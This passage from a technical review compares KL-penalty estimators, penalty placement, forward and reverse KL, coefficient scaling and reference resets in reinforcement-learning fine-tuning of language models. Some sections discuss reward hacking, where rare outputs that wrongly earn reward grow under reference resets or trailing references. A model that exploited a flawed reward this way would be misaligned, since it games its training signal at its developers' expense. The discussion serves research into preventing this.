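k2 in the loss has the correct token-level gradient for a single sample, but Shah and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The best direct evidence on it for ordinary language models comes from Tang and Munos, because their correct token-level gradient is exactly the one that k2 gives when code differentiates it. By that reading, k2 in the loss was much better than k3 in the distillation run and behind the sequence-level gradients.

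*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* compares all three estimators as part of the loss when training diffusion language models on Sudoku. The method applies each formula once to the whole response and estimates the lower bound described earlier from two random maskings. k2 trained stably and reached the highest reward. k1 improved at first, then fluctuated sharply and fell to zero reward midway through training. k3 stayed at a low reward throughout.

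The recorded training curves show why. k3's estimate and its gradient had rare, extreme spikes. If the two log-bounds differ by 10 in the direction that makes k3's exponent positive, the exponential is about 22,000, while k2 is only 50. k1's estimate of the KL fell far below zero, which is impossible for a true KL, and its gradient grew uncontrollably. The method uses each batch for eight updates, so most updates use samples from an earlier policy. With k1 in the loss, these updates keep lowering the probability of the same responses, which by itself would drive the estimate negative.

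The result for k3 needs to be checked against the code. The paper's main text gives the correct formula, but its appendix inverts the ratio and changes the sign of the logarithm. Averaged over the policy's samples, the appendix formula is larger than the KL whenever the two models differ. If the runs used it, they did not test k3. Even if they used the correct formula, k3 failed because the log-ratio of a whole response was exponentiated. Per-token k3, as used in GRPO, avoids this. The ablation is good evidence for k2 when only sequence-level probabilities are available, but weak evidence about per-token estimators.

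All of these reinforcement-learning comparisons use rewards that a program can check. Scores from a reward model trained on human preferences become less trustworthy as the policy drifts. With such a model, a placement that constrains the policy loosely would score higher but might produce worse text. A comparison of estimators for preference training should therefore use people, or a second model that played no part in training, to judge the outputs.

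### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer test would give each placement its own range of coefficients and compare runs that end at the same distance from the reference. Amini and colleagues did something close to this when they trained 18 film-review models with each of two estimators and counted which ones lay on the best frontier of reward against KL. Applied to the question here, the procedure would be:

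1. Train each placement at several values of $\beta$, with at least three training seeds at each, and include runs with no penalty.
2. Use the same advantage formula, clipping and sampling lag in every run. Otherwise the penalty passes through different machinery, and its strength changes for reasons unrelated to the estimator.
3. Measure drift in the same way for all finished models, on fresh samples. The exact next-token KL summed along each response would suit. The estimates in training logs won't do, since k2's value is biased and k3's can miss rare tokens.
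4. Report the forward KL too. A run with k3 in the loss restrains the forward KL at each token, so a plot against the reverse KL alone would favour its competitor.
5. Plot held-out accuracy against drift, in the trained subject and in others, both at temperature 1 and with the most likely answer.

Such a plot would separate two comparisons that the published results combine. The first is the best score each placement can reach, which matters to a developer with a reliable reward and time to tune $\beta$. The second is how much reward each placement earns for a fixed amount of drift, which matters to a developer who fears the reward is flawed. Putting k1 in the reward could reach the highest score yet earn the same reward as the other placements at equal drift.

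The full experiment would take considerable but not prohibitive compute. It needs 27 runs per model: 24 to test four coefficients with three seeds at each of the two stable placements, and three with no penalty. Shah and colleagues ran each of their on-policy experiments on eight A100 GPUs. Until someone runs the full experiment, the both-places test is probably the most informative result on placement for reinforcement learning with fresh samples, because it shows several correct implementations beating k3 in the loss. It covers only one model, one dataset and one value of $\beta$.

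## Does a forward KL penalty preserve more diversity and knowledge than a reverse one?

The comparisons so far mostly measured how often a single answer is right. Training can raise that accuracy while the model loses diversity (the range of correct solutions it still produces) or knowledge (skills that the reward does not measure). Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right, measures diversity indirectly. A model that solves every problem with probability 0.5 has a single-answer accuracy of 50% and a Pass@8 of 99.6%, while a model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% on both.

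The strongest published results for forward KL come from Li and colleagues, who argue that it preserves both diversity and knowledge. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards. The evidence best supports a narrower claim than Li and colleagues make, which is that training on the reference model's own correct answers protects a model, but a forward KL computed on the policy's own text probably protects it much less.

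### Rehearsing what the model could already do

Li and colleagues blame the reverse KL for narrowing the policy, and say that dropping the penalty leaves nothing to stop the model drifting from what it knew. A forward KL, in their view, works as rehearsal, because it averages over the reference's outputs. Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), works as follows:

1. Before training, the initial model answers each training problem eight times.
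2. Problems it gets right at least 6 times (for a Llama model) or 7 times (for a Qwen model) go into a "near-perfect" set. The model then answers each of these once more. The problem stays in the set only if that answer is also right, and the program stores the answer.
3. On all other problems, training uses the reward alone, with GRPO's clipped objective and no KL term.
4. On the near-perfect problems, training uses no reward. The loss is the forward KL, estimated from the stored answer and multiplied by a coefficient $\eta$.

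For a stored answer $a$ to a prompt $x$, the forward-KL loss is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x) - \log \pi(a \mid x)$. The first term is constant, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. The gradient is $-\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x)$, the same as in ordinary supervised training on a verified answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call the method a form of experience replay. Each update combines 2,048 fresh responses with 256 stored ones.

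They also tried the Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of the forward KL, again on stored answers. In the main SQL experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a set of questions that the model answers by writing SQL database queries. They then tested it on Bird, on Spider, another SQL benchmark, and on six sets of maths problems unrelated to the training. The figures are percentages. The maths column averages Pass@k over the six sets, with $k$ between 8 and 64.

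| Method | Bird, most likely answer | Bird Pass@8 | Bird Pass@16 | Spider Pass@16 | Unrelated maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
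| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On Bird, the forward and reverse versions perform about equally, with forward KL ahead by 0.3 points at Pass@8 and behind by 0.2 at Pass@16. All the trained models fall below the starting model at Pass@16. The evidence for forward KL comes from the other two tests, where it leads reverse KL by 5 points on Spider and by 12.5 on maths. Li and colleagues also took the problems the starting model had solved within eight attempts and counted how many the trained model still solved. The reverse-KL model retained many on Bird but only about as many as plain GRPO on Spider.

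On Spider, the Pass@16 of a 32-billion-parameter SQL model fell much less, from 93.6% to 92.4% with GRPO and to 93.3% with the forward-KL version. Larger or more specialised models may therefore need less protection from this loss. The experiment included no reverse-KL run.

### The maths runs

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with maths as the training task. The average Pass@k over seven test sets was:

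| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.06 | 65.39 |
| GRPO, no KL | 51.80 | 67.71 |
| Reverse KL | 49.64 | 68.01 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 54.44 | 70.39 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 54.23 | 70.74 |

The forward version scores higher than the reverse version on both models, but the averages weight a 30-problem competition as heavily as a set of several hundred problems. For Qwen, the whole 2.4-point gap comes from two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025, and the differences on the other five sets add up to zero. For Llama, about three quarters of the 4.8-point gap comes from six problems on one set and three on another. The maths runs are therefore weak evidence about which direction is better. They are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning reduced the Llama model's coverage while raising its average accuracy per answer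 only from 20.0% to between 20.1% and 22.1%.

### How much of the gain comes from the divergence?

The reverse-KL baseline and DPH-RL differ in more than the direction of the KL. The baseline applies both the reward and the penalty to all 8,958 Bird problems. DPH-RL removes the 2,248 near-perfect problems from reward training and instead trains on answers to them that the reference model wrote and a checker approved.

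Removing the mastered problems from reward training seems to account for part of the gain on Spider. DAPO, which has the same clipping range but applies reward training to all problems, gets 76.7% Pass@16. The Jensen-Shannon version gets 84.1% at the best value of $\eta$ and 80.8% at $\eta = 0.01$, a twentieth of that value, where the penalty is nearly switched off. So a little over half of the 7.4-point gain over DAPO remains with almost no penalty. On Bird, the weak version gets 68.1% Pass@16, slightly below DAPO, so all of the gain there comes from the penalty.

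The baseline's gradient may have been that of a forward KL rather than a reverse one. Li and colleagues describe the baseline as the standard GRPO implementation in the verl library, with a token-level KL in the loss, but they don't name the estimator. If it was k3, as in GRPO's published objective, its average gradient on fresh samples was that of a forward KL at each token, as an earlier section derived. The experiment would then have compared two forward penalties, one computed on the policy's own text and one on verified text from the reference. That would explain why the results differed so much on unfamiliar tasks, because the policy's own text contains no examples of what the policy has stopped doing.

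The comparison between divergences within DPH-RL looks cleaner, since those runs share the same stored answers. Li and colleagues tried three α-divergences between the two KLs, all with $\eta = 0.01$. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 to 83.6 as the divergence moved from the reverse KL towards the forward KL, and the forward KL itself gave 85.7. The order was the same on Bird. However, the penalties also differ in strength. If the policy has made a stored answer half as likely as it was, the weight on $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.37, 0.41 and 0.46 for the three α-divergences and 1 for the forward KL. The improvement could therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than from the direction of the KL.

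The Jensen-Shannon version needed a larger coefficient for a similar reason. Its weight on a stored answer is $\tfrac{u}{2}\log\tfrac{2u}{u+1}$, where $u$ is the policy's probability of the answer divided by the reference's. This weight is zero at $u = 1$, while the forward KL always raises the answer's probability with weight 1. Li and colleagues chose coefficients of 0.2 for Jensen-Shannon and 0.01 for the forward KL. With these, an answer that has become half as likely gets an upward push of 0.02 from Jensen-Shannon and 0.01 from the forward KL. If the answer has become twice as likely, Jensen-Shannon pushes it down by 0.06, while the forward KL still pushes it up by 0.01. Although Jensen-Shannon restrains the policy and the forward KL continues supervised training, their results are close. This suggests that the verified answers and the data split, which both versions share, matter more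 than the divergence.

The results on unrelated maths are harder to explain by mass-covering. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves a lower bound on the forward KL. If the data give a group of answers a total probability $a$ and the policy gives them $b$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \Vert \pi) \ge a \log \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log \frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The bound grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero only if $a$ is positive. With $a = 0$, it is smallest at $b = 0$, so the policy can abandon those answers without penalty. The stored answers in the SQL runs contain no maths, so the forward KL doesn't directly penalise forgetting it. Whatever protected the maths must have worked through the network's shared weights. The rehearsal gradient may have cancelled some of the damage from reward training, or the weights may have moved less. Li and colleagues don't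 report how far each model moved, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

Two further details make the exact margins less certain. For each method in the Llama SQL experiments, Li and colleagues trained three models and kept the one with the highest Pass@16 on Bird, which is also a test set. The reverse-KL model also scored 3.9 points lower on the unrelated maths than GRPO with no penalty. It is odd that a penalty towards the starting model left the policy further below that model's score. Three problems on AIME 2024 account for 1.7 of those points.

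### More rehearsal keeps more and teaches less

Li and colleagues varied how many problems they used for rehearsal in the Jensen-Shannon version. In the "Full Data" setting, they used every problem for both reward training and rehearsal.

| Setting | Problems rehearsed | Problems with reward | Bird, most likely answer | Bird Pass@16 | Spider Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | 0 | 8,958 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 |
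| Right 8 times in 8 | 692 | 8,266 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| Right at least 6 times | 2,248 | 6,710 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| Right at least 5 times | 3,175 | 5,783 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| Full Data | 8,958 | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

Full Data has the best coverage and is the only setting to beat the starting model's 75.0% on Bird. It also has the lowest single-answer accuracy, below plain GRPO's 58.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the stored answers for hard problems. If the starting model solved a problem once in eight attempts, the program has to store that one success, which may be a fluke. The policy can then satisfy both the reward and the penalty by copying that answer, without learning anything general.

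Their explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that Full Data restrains the policy on every problem and so keeps it closer to its starting point in both accuracy and coverage. The first rehearsal setting is probably the most useful for a developer. With 692 problems, about 8% of the data, it beat DAPO on every measure in the table. The program kept all eight stored answers per problem, so the policy rehearsed several solutions to each. Li and colleagues recommend this setting as the default.

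They also built a model that solves SQL problems in five distinct styles, trained it, and sampled 32 answers per question. After GRPO with the reverse KL, most answers were in a single style, while the forward version kept much more of the mixture. An exact reverse KL penalty would not have caused this collapse. At a small $\beta$, the best policy weights each style by how often the reference gets the right answer with it. If one style succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the best policy favours the first by only 1.2 to 1. The collapse more likely came from training, which reinforces whichever style succeeds early and then samples it more. Stored answers counter this because they still include styles the policy has stopped sampling.

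This mechanism suggests a test that would take little compute, but nobody seems to have published it. Two runs would rehearse the same stored answers, one with the forward KL and one with a different loss tuned to the same drift. A third run would apply a correct token-level forward KL to the policy's own text. If the third run lost the styles, that would mean the source of the text is what preserves them.

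### The argument that direction is secondary

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the best policy, the one that an exact penalty would produce with perfect training. Under the reverse KL, the odds between any two answers are

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

So when $\beta$ is 0.001, a value they call common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that started out equally likely about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two answers have equal rewards, their odds stay at the reference model's under either penalty, as an earlier section showed, so weakening the penalty never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common correct one.

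When one answer has a higher reward but a lower reference probability than another, $\beta$ determines which one the reverse-KL policy favors. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good groups of answers, one with reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, the other with reward 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. Setting the formula to zero gives $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$. In the simulation, the reverse-KL policy switched from the first group to the second between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$, as predicted.

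Dymetman gives an example with right-or-wrong rewards in which the objective with a weak penalty ranks the less diverse of two policies higher. Three of the five possible outputs are right. One policy stays close to the filtered model (the reference restricted to right answers) but is wrong 7% of the time. The other is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second earns 0.05 more reward and is 0.78 nats further from the reference in reverse KL, so the penalised objective ranks it higher whenever $\beta$ is below about $0.05/0.78 \approx 0.064$.

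The forward penalty has a further problem that its mass-covering reputation hides. Its gradient, written as one sum, is

$$\nabla J_{\text{fwd}} = \sum_y \big[\pi(y) R(y) + \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]\, \nabla \log \pi(y).$$

Zhang and Ba also split the objective into a reward term and a term that imitates the reference's samples. When rewards are never negative, each update fits the policy to a target proportional to the sum of two parts: the policy's own probability times the reward, and the reference's probability times $\beta$. Suppose answers A and B are both right and earn a reward of 1, the reference gives each 0.5, and the policy has drifted to 0.9 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target weights are 0.95 and 0.15, or 86% and 14%, so the update moves the policy only slightly back towards B. At $\beta = 0.01$ the target gives A nearly 90%. A true forward-KL fit to the reference filtered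 for right answers would aim for 50% each from the start. More generally, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target makes the gradient of a forward-penalised objective equal to a forward-KL gradient for arbitrary rewards.

To test the argument on a language model, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with the same reward for both. Across a range of $\beta$ and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The forward penalty was no better than the reverse at preventing this.

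The result supports the practical warning more than the theory behind it. If the starting model wrote 1 four times as often as 2, the best policy would do the same, and would still write 2 in a fifth of its answers. The objective leads to complete collapse only if the starting model hardly ever wrote 2. Otherwise, collapse happens because training falls short of the optimum, as in the five-styles experiment. In the first version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues say that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the relative magnitudes of the rewards and reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. They softened this claim for the 2026 conference version, whose abstract says that the type of penalty, the rewards, the reference and the coefficient jointly set the target.

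Their argument is about several good answers to one prompt. Li and colleagues found their largest gains in how much maths a model still knows after training on SQL, which that argument doesn't cover, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

### Changing the target instead of the penalty

If the best policy for an objective is not diverse, a developer can change the objective so that it is. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by raising the reward of unlikely good answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer in the batch that the reference likes most, $z$, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

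$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the earlier example with a common right answer (0.25) and a rare one (0.05), the bonus at $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \ln 5 \approx 0.16$. Under the reverse KL, the best policy gives each right answer a probability of almost exactly one half. The bonus was designed around the reverse KL, and with an exact forward penalty it overshoots, giving the common answer 0.15 and the rare one 0.79. But GX-Chen and colleagues report even coverage with both penalties in a simulation. They also outline a variant that changes the reference along with the reward, which may suit the forward KL better.

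In the 1-or-2 test, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often while keeping the format correct. The experiments on open-ended chat questions used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a learned reward. They measured quality with a second reward model and counted how many functionally distinct answers the Qwen model gave.

| Method | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers |
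| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The forward version leads the reverse one on both measures, but by only 1 to 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

MARA has a cost that matters when the reward is flawed. Adding the bonus to the reverse KL penalty on a good answer gives

$$\bar{R}(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = R(z) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \beta \log \pi(y).$$

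The reference's probability for $y$ has cancelled, so among answers above the threshold, only a reward for spreading probability across them remains. Nothing keeps the policy close to text that the reference would plausibly write. This is fine for choosing between 1 and 2, but for long responses scored by a learned model, it removes the protection against strange outputs that was a main reason for the penalty.

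An older line of work chooses the target first and then fits the policy to it. Dymetman traces this work from Khalifa and colleagues (2021) through several later papers to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. For right-or-wrong rewards, the natural target is the filtered model, and the policy has to be fitted with the forward KL because the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that sometimes makes a mistake. Minimising this forward KL amounts to supervised training on the reference's correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret STaR and RAFT, which select a model's good outputs and train on them, as approximations of this fit.

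A policy that covers the filtered model but can't match it exactly will also give probability to wrong answers, as an earlier section showed with two-token responses. Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences to choose a point between coverage and precision. In the two-token example, with $\alpha = 0$ for the forward KL and $\alpha = 1$ for the reverse, the best fit to the filtered model switches abruptly at $\alpha = 1/2$ from covering both right answers to always writing one of them.

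If a more capable policy could cover two equally likely right answers while being wrong only 10% of the time, covering both would give a lower divergence than collapsing onto one for any $\alpha$ up to about 0.87. This is a reason to expect that larger models can be trained with $\alpha$ nearer the reverse KL without losing coverage.

Two other proposals from 2026 aim at targets that depend on the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. If the code treats the divided reward as a constant, the average gradient is

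$$\sum_o p(o)\, \frac{r(o)}{p(o)}\, \nabla \log p(o) = \sum_o r(o)\, \nabla \log p(o),$$

which is a forward-KL fit to a distribution proportional to the reward. Two outcomes with equal rewards then end up equally likely, whatever the reference thought of them. A reverse KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse in this scheme. It only moves the result towards the reference. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, the two right answers get about 0.52 and 0.48, where the ordinary objective gives 0.83 and 0.17.

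Estimating $p(o)$ is difficult. If an outcome is a whole response, its probability is tiny and the scaled reward is enormous. If an outcome is a final answer, the program has to estimate its probability from samples. A maths problem with one right answer then has only one good outcome, so the scaling can't preserve different ways of reaching that answer.

A different group, Li, Li and colleagues, proposed Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) in 2026, which doesn't need these probabilities for every possible response. It approximates a forward KL by pulling the policy towards a target that covers only the responses sampled for a prompt, weighted in proportion to their rewards. Like any method that learns from the policy's own samples, it can't bring back a solution that no longer appears in them.

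### Forward KL and entropy measured during training

The Qwen runs by Shah and colleagues, described in the last section, are the closest to direct evidence that the accidental forward penalty in GRPO keeps a policy broader than a correct reverse penalty does. With k3 in the loss, the forward KL from the reference stayed lower and entropy ended higher than with k1 in the reward, though part of the difference may be because a forward penalty constrains the policy more strongly at equal $\beta$.

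The k1 model was also more accurate, but Shah and colleagues don't attribute that directly to its lower entropy. Their experiment couldn't have shown that lower entropy caused the higher accuracy, because the placement changed both the entropy and the gradient. They also averaged scores over individual answers, and the other model could have scored higher on Pass@k.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares the two KL directions within a single method. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths, the reverse KL worked better than the forward KL. The paper suggests that the forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. The choice between the k1 and k3 estimators also mattered more for the forward KL, possibly because of noise from tokens that the policy rarely draws.

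In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, the forward KL penalty lost its lead over the reverse penalty once the reverse penalty had an added entropy term, which spreads probability away from the top tokens. The forward KL's advantage on that task seems to have come from this spreading, which a developer can add to either penalty. But an entropy term can't preserve the starting model's abilities the way Li and colleagues did with stored answers, because it spreads probability over right and wrong tokens alike and contains no information about what the starting model could do.

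## How do the coefficient and the choice of reference change how tightly the policy is held?

The direction of the KL, the estimator and the placement of the penalty determine what the penalty acts on. How far the policy moves also depends on the coefficient $\beta$ and on the reference model, which some training recipes change during the run.

### What "tightly held" can mean

People who call a penalty tight may mean that its gradient is large, that the reverse KL has stayed small, that the forward KL has stayed small, or that the policy almost never does what the reference would almost never do. A penalty can meet some of these criteria and not others. In the two-token example with an even reference, moving the policy from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.99, 0.01) more than triples the reverse KL and multiplies the forward KL by seven, but cuts the reverse-KL gradient to a fifth.

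A small KL limits rare behaviour, but how much depends on the direction. Suppose a certain kind of output has probability $q$ under the reference and $p$ under the policy. Sorting all outputs into "this kind" and "everything else" can only lower a KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the reference produces an output once in a million responses, a reverse KL of 0.1 nats allows the policy to produce it up to 1.2% of the time. The same bound applies to the forward KL with the policy's and reference's probabilities swapped, so 0.1 nats allows up to 9.5%. Over a 1,000-token response, 0.1 nats averages only 0.0001 nats per token, which is easy to overlook in a training log.

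The logged value of k1 or k3 estimates the reverse KL if the tokens were sampled from the current policy. It doesn't measure how strongly the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference, and that pull averages zero when k1 is in the loss. It also doesn't measure the forward KL, which k3 restrains when it is in the loss.

The mean log-ratio also hides rare outputs. If 1% of responses are an output that the reference would produce once in $10^{20}$ samples, the mean is only 0.40 nats, but each of those responses has a log-ratio of 41. Printing the largest log-ratio in each batch next to the mean would reveal these outputs.

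### Why the same β can be strong or weak

The best policy under a reverse KL penalty depends on rewards only through $R/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Reward scales differ: *DAPO* (2025), a GRPO variant, scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, which is twice the gap between 1 and 0. Under GRPO, however, a penalty outside the advantage has the same strength whether a right answer earns 1 or 100, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any rescaling.

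The penalty grows with response length because it sums KL over all tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token response accumulates 1 nat and an 8,000-token response accumulates 8. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty subtracts 0.01 from the reward for the short response and 0.08 for the long one, while the reward for a right answer is 1 in both cases. If the code subtracts the mean log-ratio per token instead of the sum, the penalty on the long response is 8,000 times weaker.

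Training time matters because the formulas for the best policy describe where training ends, and many runs stop long before that. Zhang and Ba analyse the path with a simple model. Along one direction in the space of weights, each step adds $\alpha g$ from the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $g$ the reward gradient. The penalty takes back $\alpha\beta\lambda$ times the current distance from the reference, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to that direction. For a fixed reference, their formula gives a distance after $k$ steps of

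$$\delta_k = \alpha g\, \frac{1 - (1 - \alpha\beta\lambda)^k}{\alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

While $k$ is much smaller than $1/(\alpha\beta\lambda)$, the drift is about $\alpha g k$, which does not depend on $\beta$. If $\alpha\lambda = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty reduces the drift by 11% after 250 steps and by 80% after 5,000. With $\beta = 0.01$, it reduces the drift by 1% after 250 steps and by 21% after 5,000. The model assumes constant $g$ and $\lambda$ and plain gradient steps, whereas real runs use optimisers that rescale each step, so only the pattern should carry over. That pattern suggests that a coefficient tuned on a short run may be far too strong for a long one.

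Published coefficients vary widely. NVIDIA researchers used 0.0001 for responses of up to about 8,000 tokens in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), and Zhang and Ba used 0.001 for maths and search. Shah and colleagues tried 0.05 to 1 on short maths answers. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud used 5 and 10 for a small model learning to add in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025). These values are a poor guide to the right coefficient for a different reward, response length or placement of the penalty.

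A developer can instead set a target KL and adjust $\beta$ during training to stay near it, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. This removes the dependence on reward scale and training time, but the developer still has to choose the target and the direction of KL.

### Resetting a fixed reference

A fixed reference eventually stops the policy from improving, because at some distance the penalty's pull matches the reward's. This is the intended effect if the reward is flawed, but it wastes training when a reliable checker provides the reward. The NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. They addressed this with a hard reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy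 and reinitialises the optimiser.

A penalty with $\beta = 0.0001$ barely changes the best policy for a reward of 0 or 1, so it is surprising that it could dominate anything. The estimator may be the cause. The formula in *Scaling Up RL* is k3, whose gradient in the loss has no upper limit. A token to which the reference gives 100,000 times the policy's probability gets a weight of about 10 from the penalty, while a typical advantage is around 1. A few such tokens could cause the KL spikes that the team saw. Resetting the reference would end the spikes at once, because it makes the reference's probabilities equal to the policy's.

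The first reset is the best evidence that the method works. Validation scores had begun to fall, and they improved again after the reset with the same settings. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as more samples per prompt. The final gains over the starting model, 14.7% on maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles, come from the whole training recipe.

Resets also remove the limit on total drift. Under an exact reverse KL penalty, one round of training to the optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, up to normalisation. After $i$ rounds with a reset between rounds, the factor is $e^{iR/\beta}$, the same as one round with coefficient $\beta/i$. In the three-answer example, the original reference is right 30% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the rounds go as follows.

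| Round | Accuracy | Reverse KL from the latest reference (nats) | Reverse KL from the original model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.8% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.01 | 1.11 |

Training code logs the KL from the latest reference. In this example, the logged KL falls while the policy moves steadily away from the original model.

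This movement is welcome when the answer is correct, but an output that wrongly earns a reward gains probability in the same way. The strange output in the earlier example has reference probability $10^{-20}$ and wrongly earns a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, it stays extremely rare with a fixed reference, but with resets its probability is 0.2% after four rounds and 98% after five.

Even so, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved results on a summarisation task with a learned reward and led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. They argue that resets implicitly keep the policy gradient small, which favours flat maxima, where small changes to a response don't change its score much. Sharp peaks in a reward model are more likely to be errors.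 Their proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which text doesn't satisfy, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. The experiment shows that resets need not cause reward hacking over a few rounds, but it doesn't show that the drift is limited.

### A reference that trails the policy

Zhang and Ba replace the occasional reset with a continuous one. Their reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

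$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{ema}} + (1 - \eta)\, \theta.$$

The method needs no extra memory, because a run with a KL penalty has to store a reference model anyway. In their simple model, the distance between the policy and the trailing reference settles at

$$\delta_* = \frac{\alpha g}{(1 - \eta) + \alpha\beta\lambda},$$

which is never more than $\alpha g/(1-\eta)$. The distance is bounded, but both models keep moving. Subtracting the penalty's pull, $\alpha\beta\lambda\,\delta_*$, from the reward's push, $\alpha g$, gives the policy's steady speed per step:

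$$\alpha g\, \frac{1 - \eta}{(1 - \eta) + \alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ the reference is fixed and the policy's speed falls to zero. With any smaller $\eta$, the policy keeps moving for as long as the reward pushes it. For instance, with $\eta = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.01$, it moves at half the speed it would have without a penalty. A trailing reference therefore limits the policy's speed. The penalty in RPG, whose reference is the policy from the previous iteration, does the same with a much shorter lag.

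Making the penalty very strong doesn't help. If $\alpha\beta\lambda$ exceeds $\eta$ in some direction, the policy overshoots the reference and oscillates around it. The oscillations grow if $\alpha\beta\lambda$ exceeds $1 + \eta$.

Zhang and Ba update the average only every ten iterations, with $\eta = 0.99$, so after 1,000 iterations the starting weights still make up about 37% of the reference. Over a short run, this is closer to a fixed reference than the formulas suggest, and the limit on how fast the policy can move becomes the main constraint only in longer runs.

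In their maths experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems and tested it on six sets. Average accuracy was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO and 52.8% with the trailing reference. The gains on AIME 2024 and 2025 together amount to about two problems out of 60, but accuracy on the much larger OlympiadBench also rose, from 50.8% to 53.9%. Pass@16 rose as well, so the looser constraint didn't seem to reduce coverage. In the search experiment, where the same change added 3.6 points, they also compared values of $\eta$ under top-k KL. A value of 0.99 did best for both directions of KL (with the added entropy term for reverse KL) and beat a fixed reference.

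These rewards came from answers that a program could check. A trailing reference is riskier with a learned reward, because it moves with the policy and so lets the policy keep drifting toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

### Loosening the penalty where the reference is unsure

Vassoyan and colleagues keep the reference fixed and weaken the penalty at some tokens. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to $N$ digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum. Most failures came from a few "critical tokens", where the model either copied another digit or treated the number as shorter than it was. The pretrained model was much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, and a mistake there almost always made the answer wrong.

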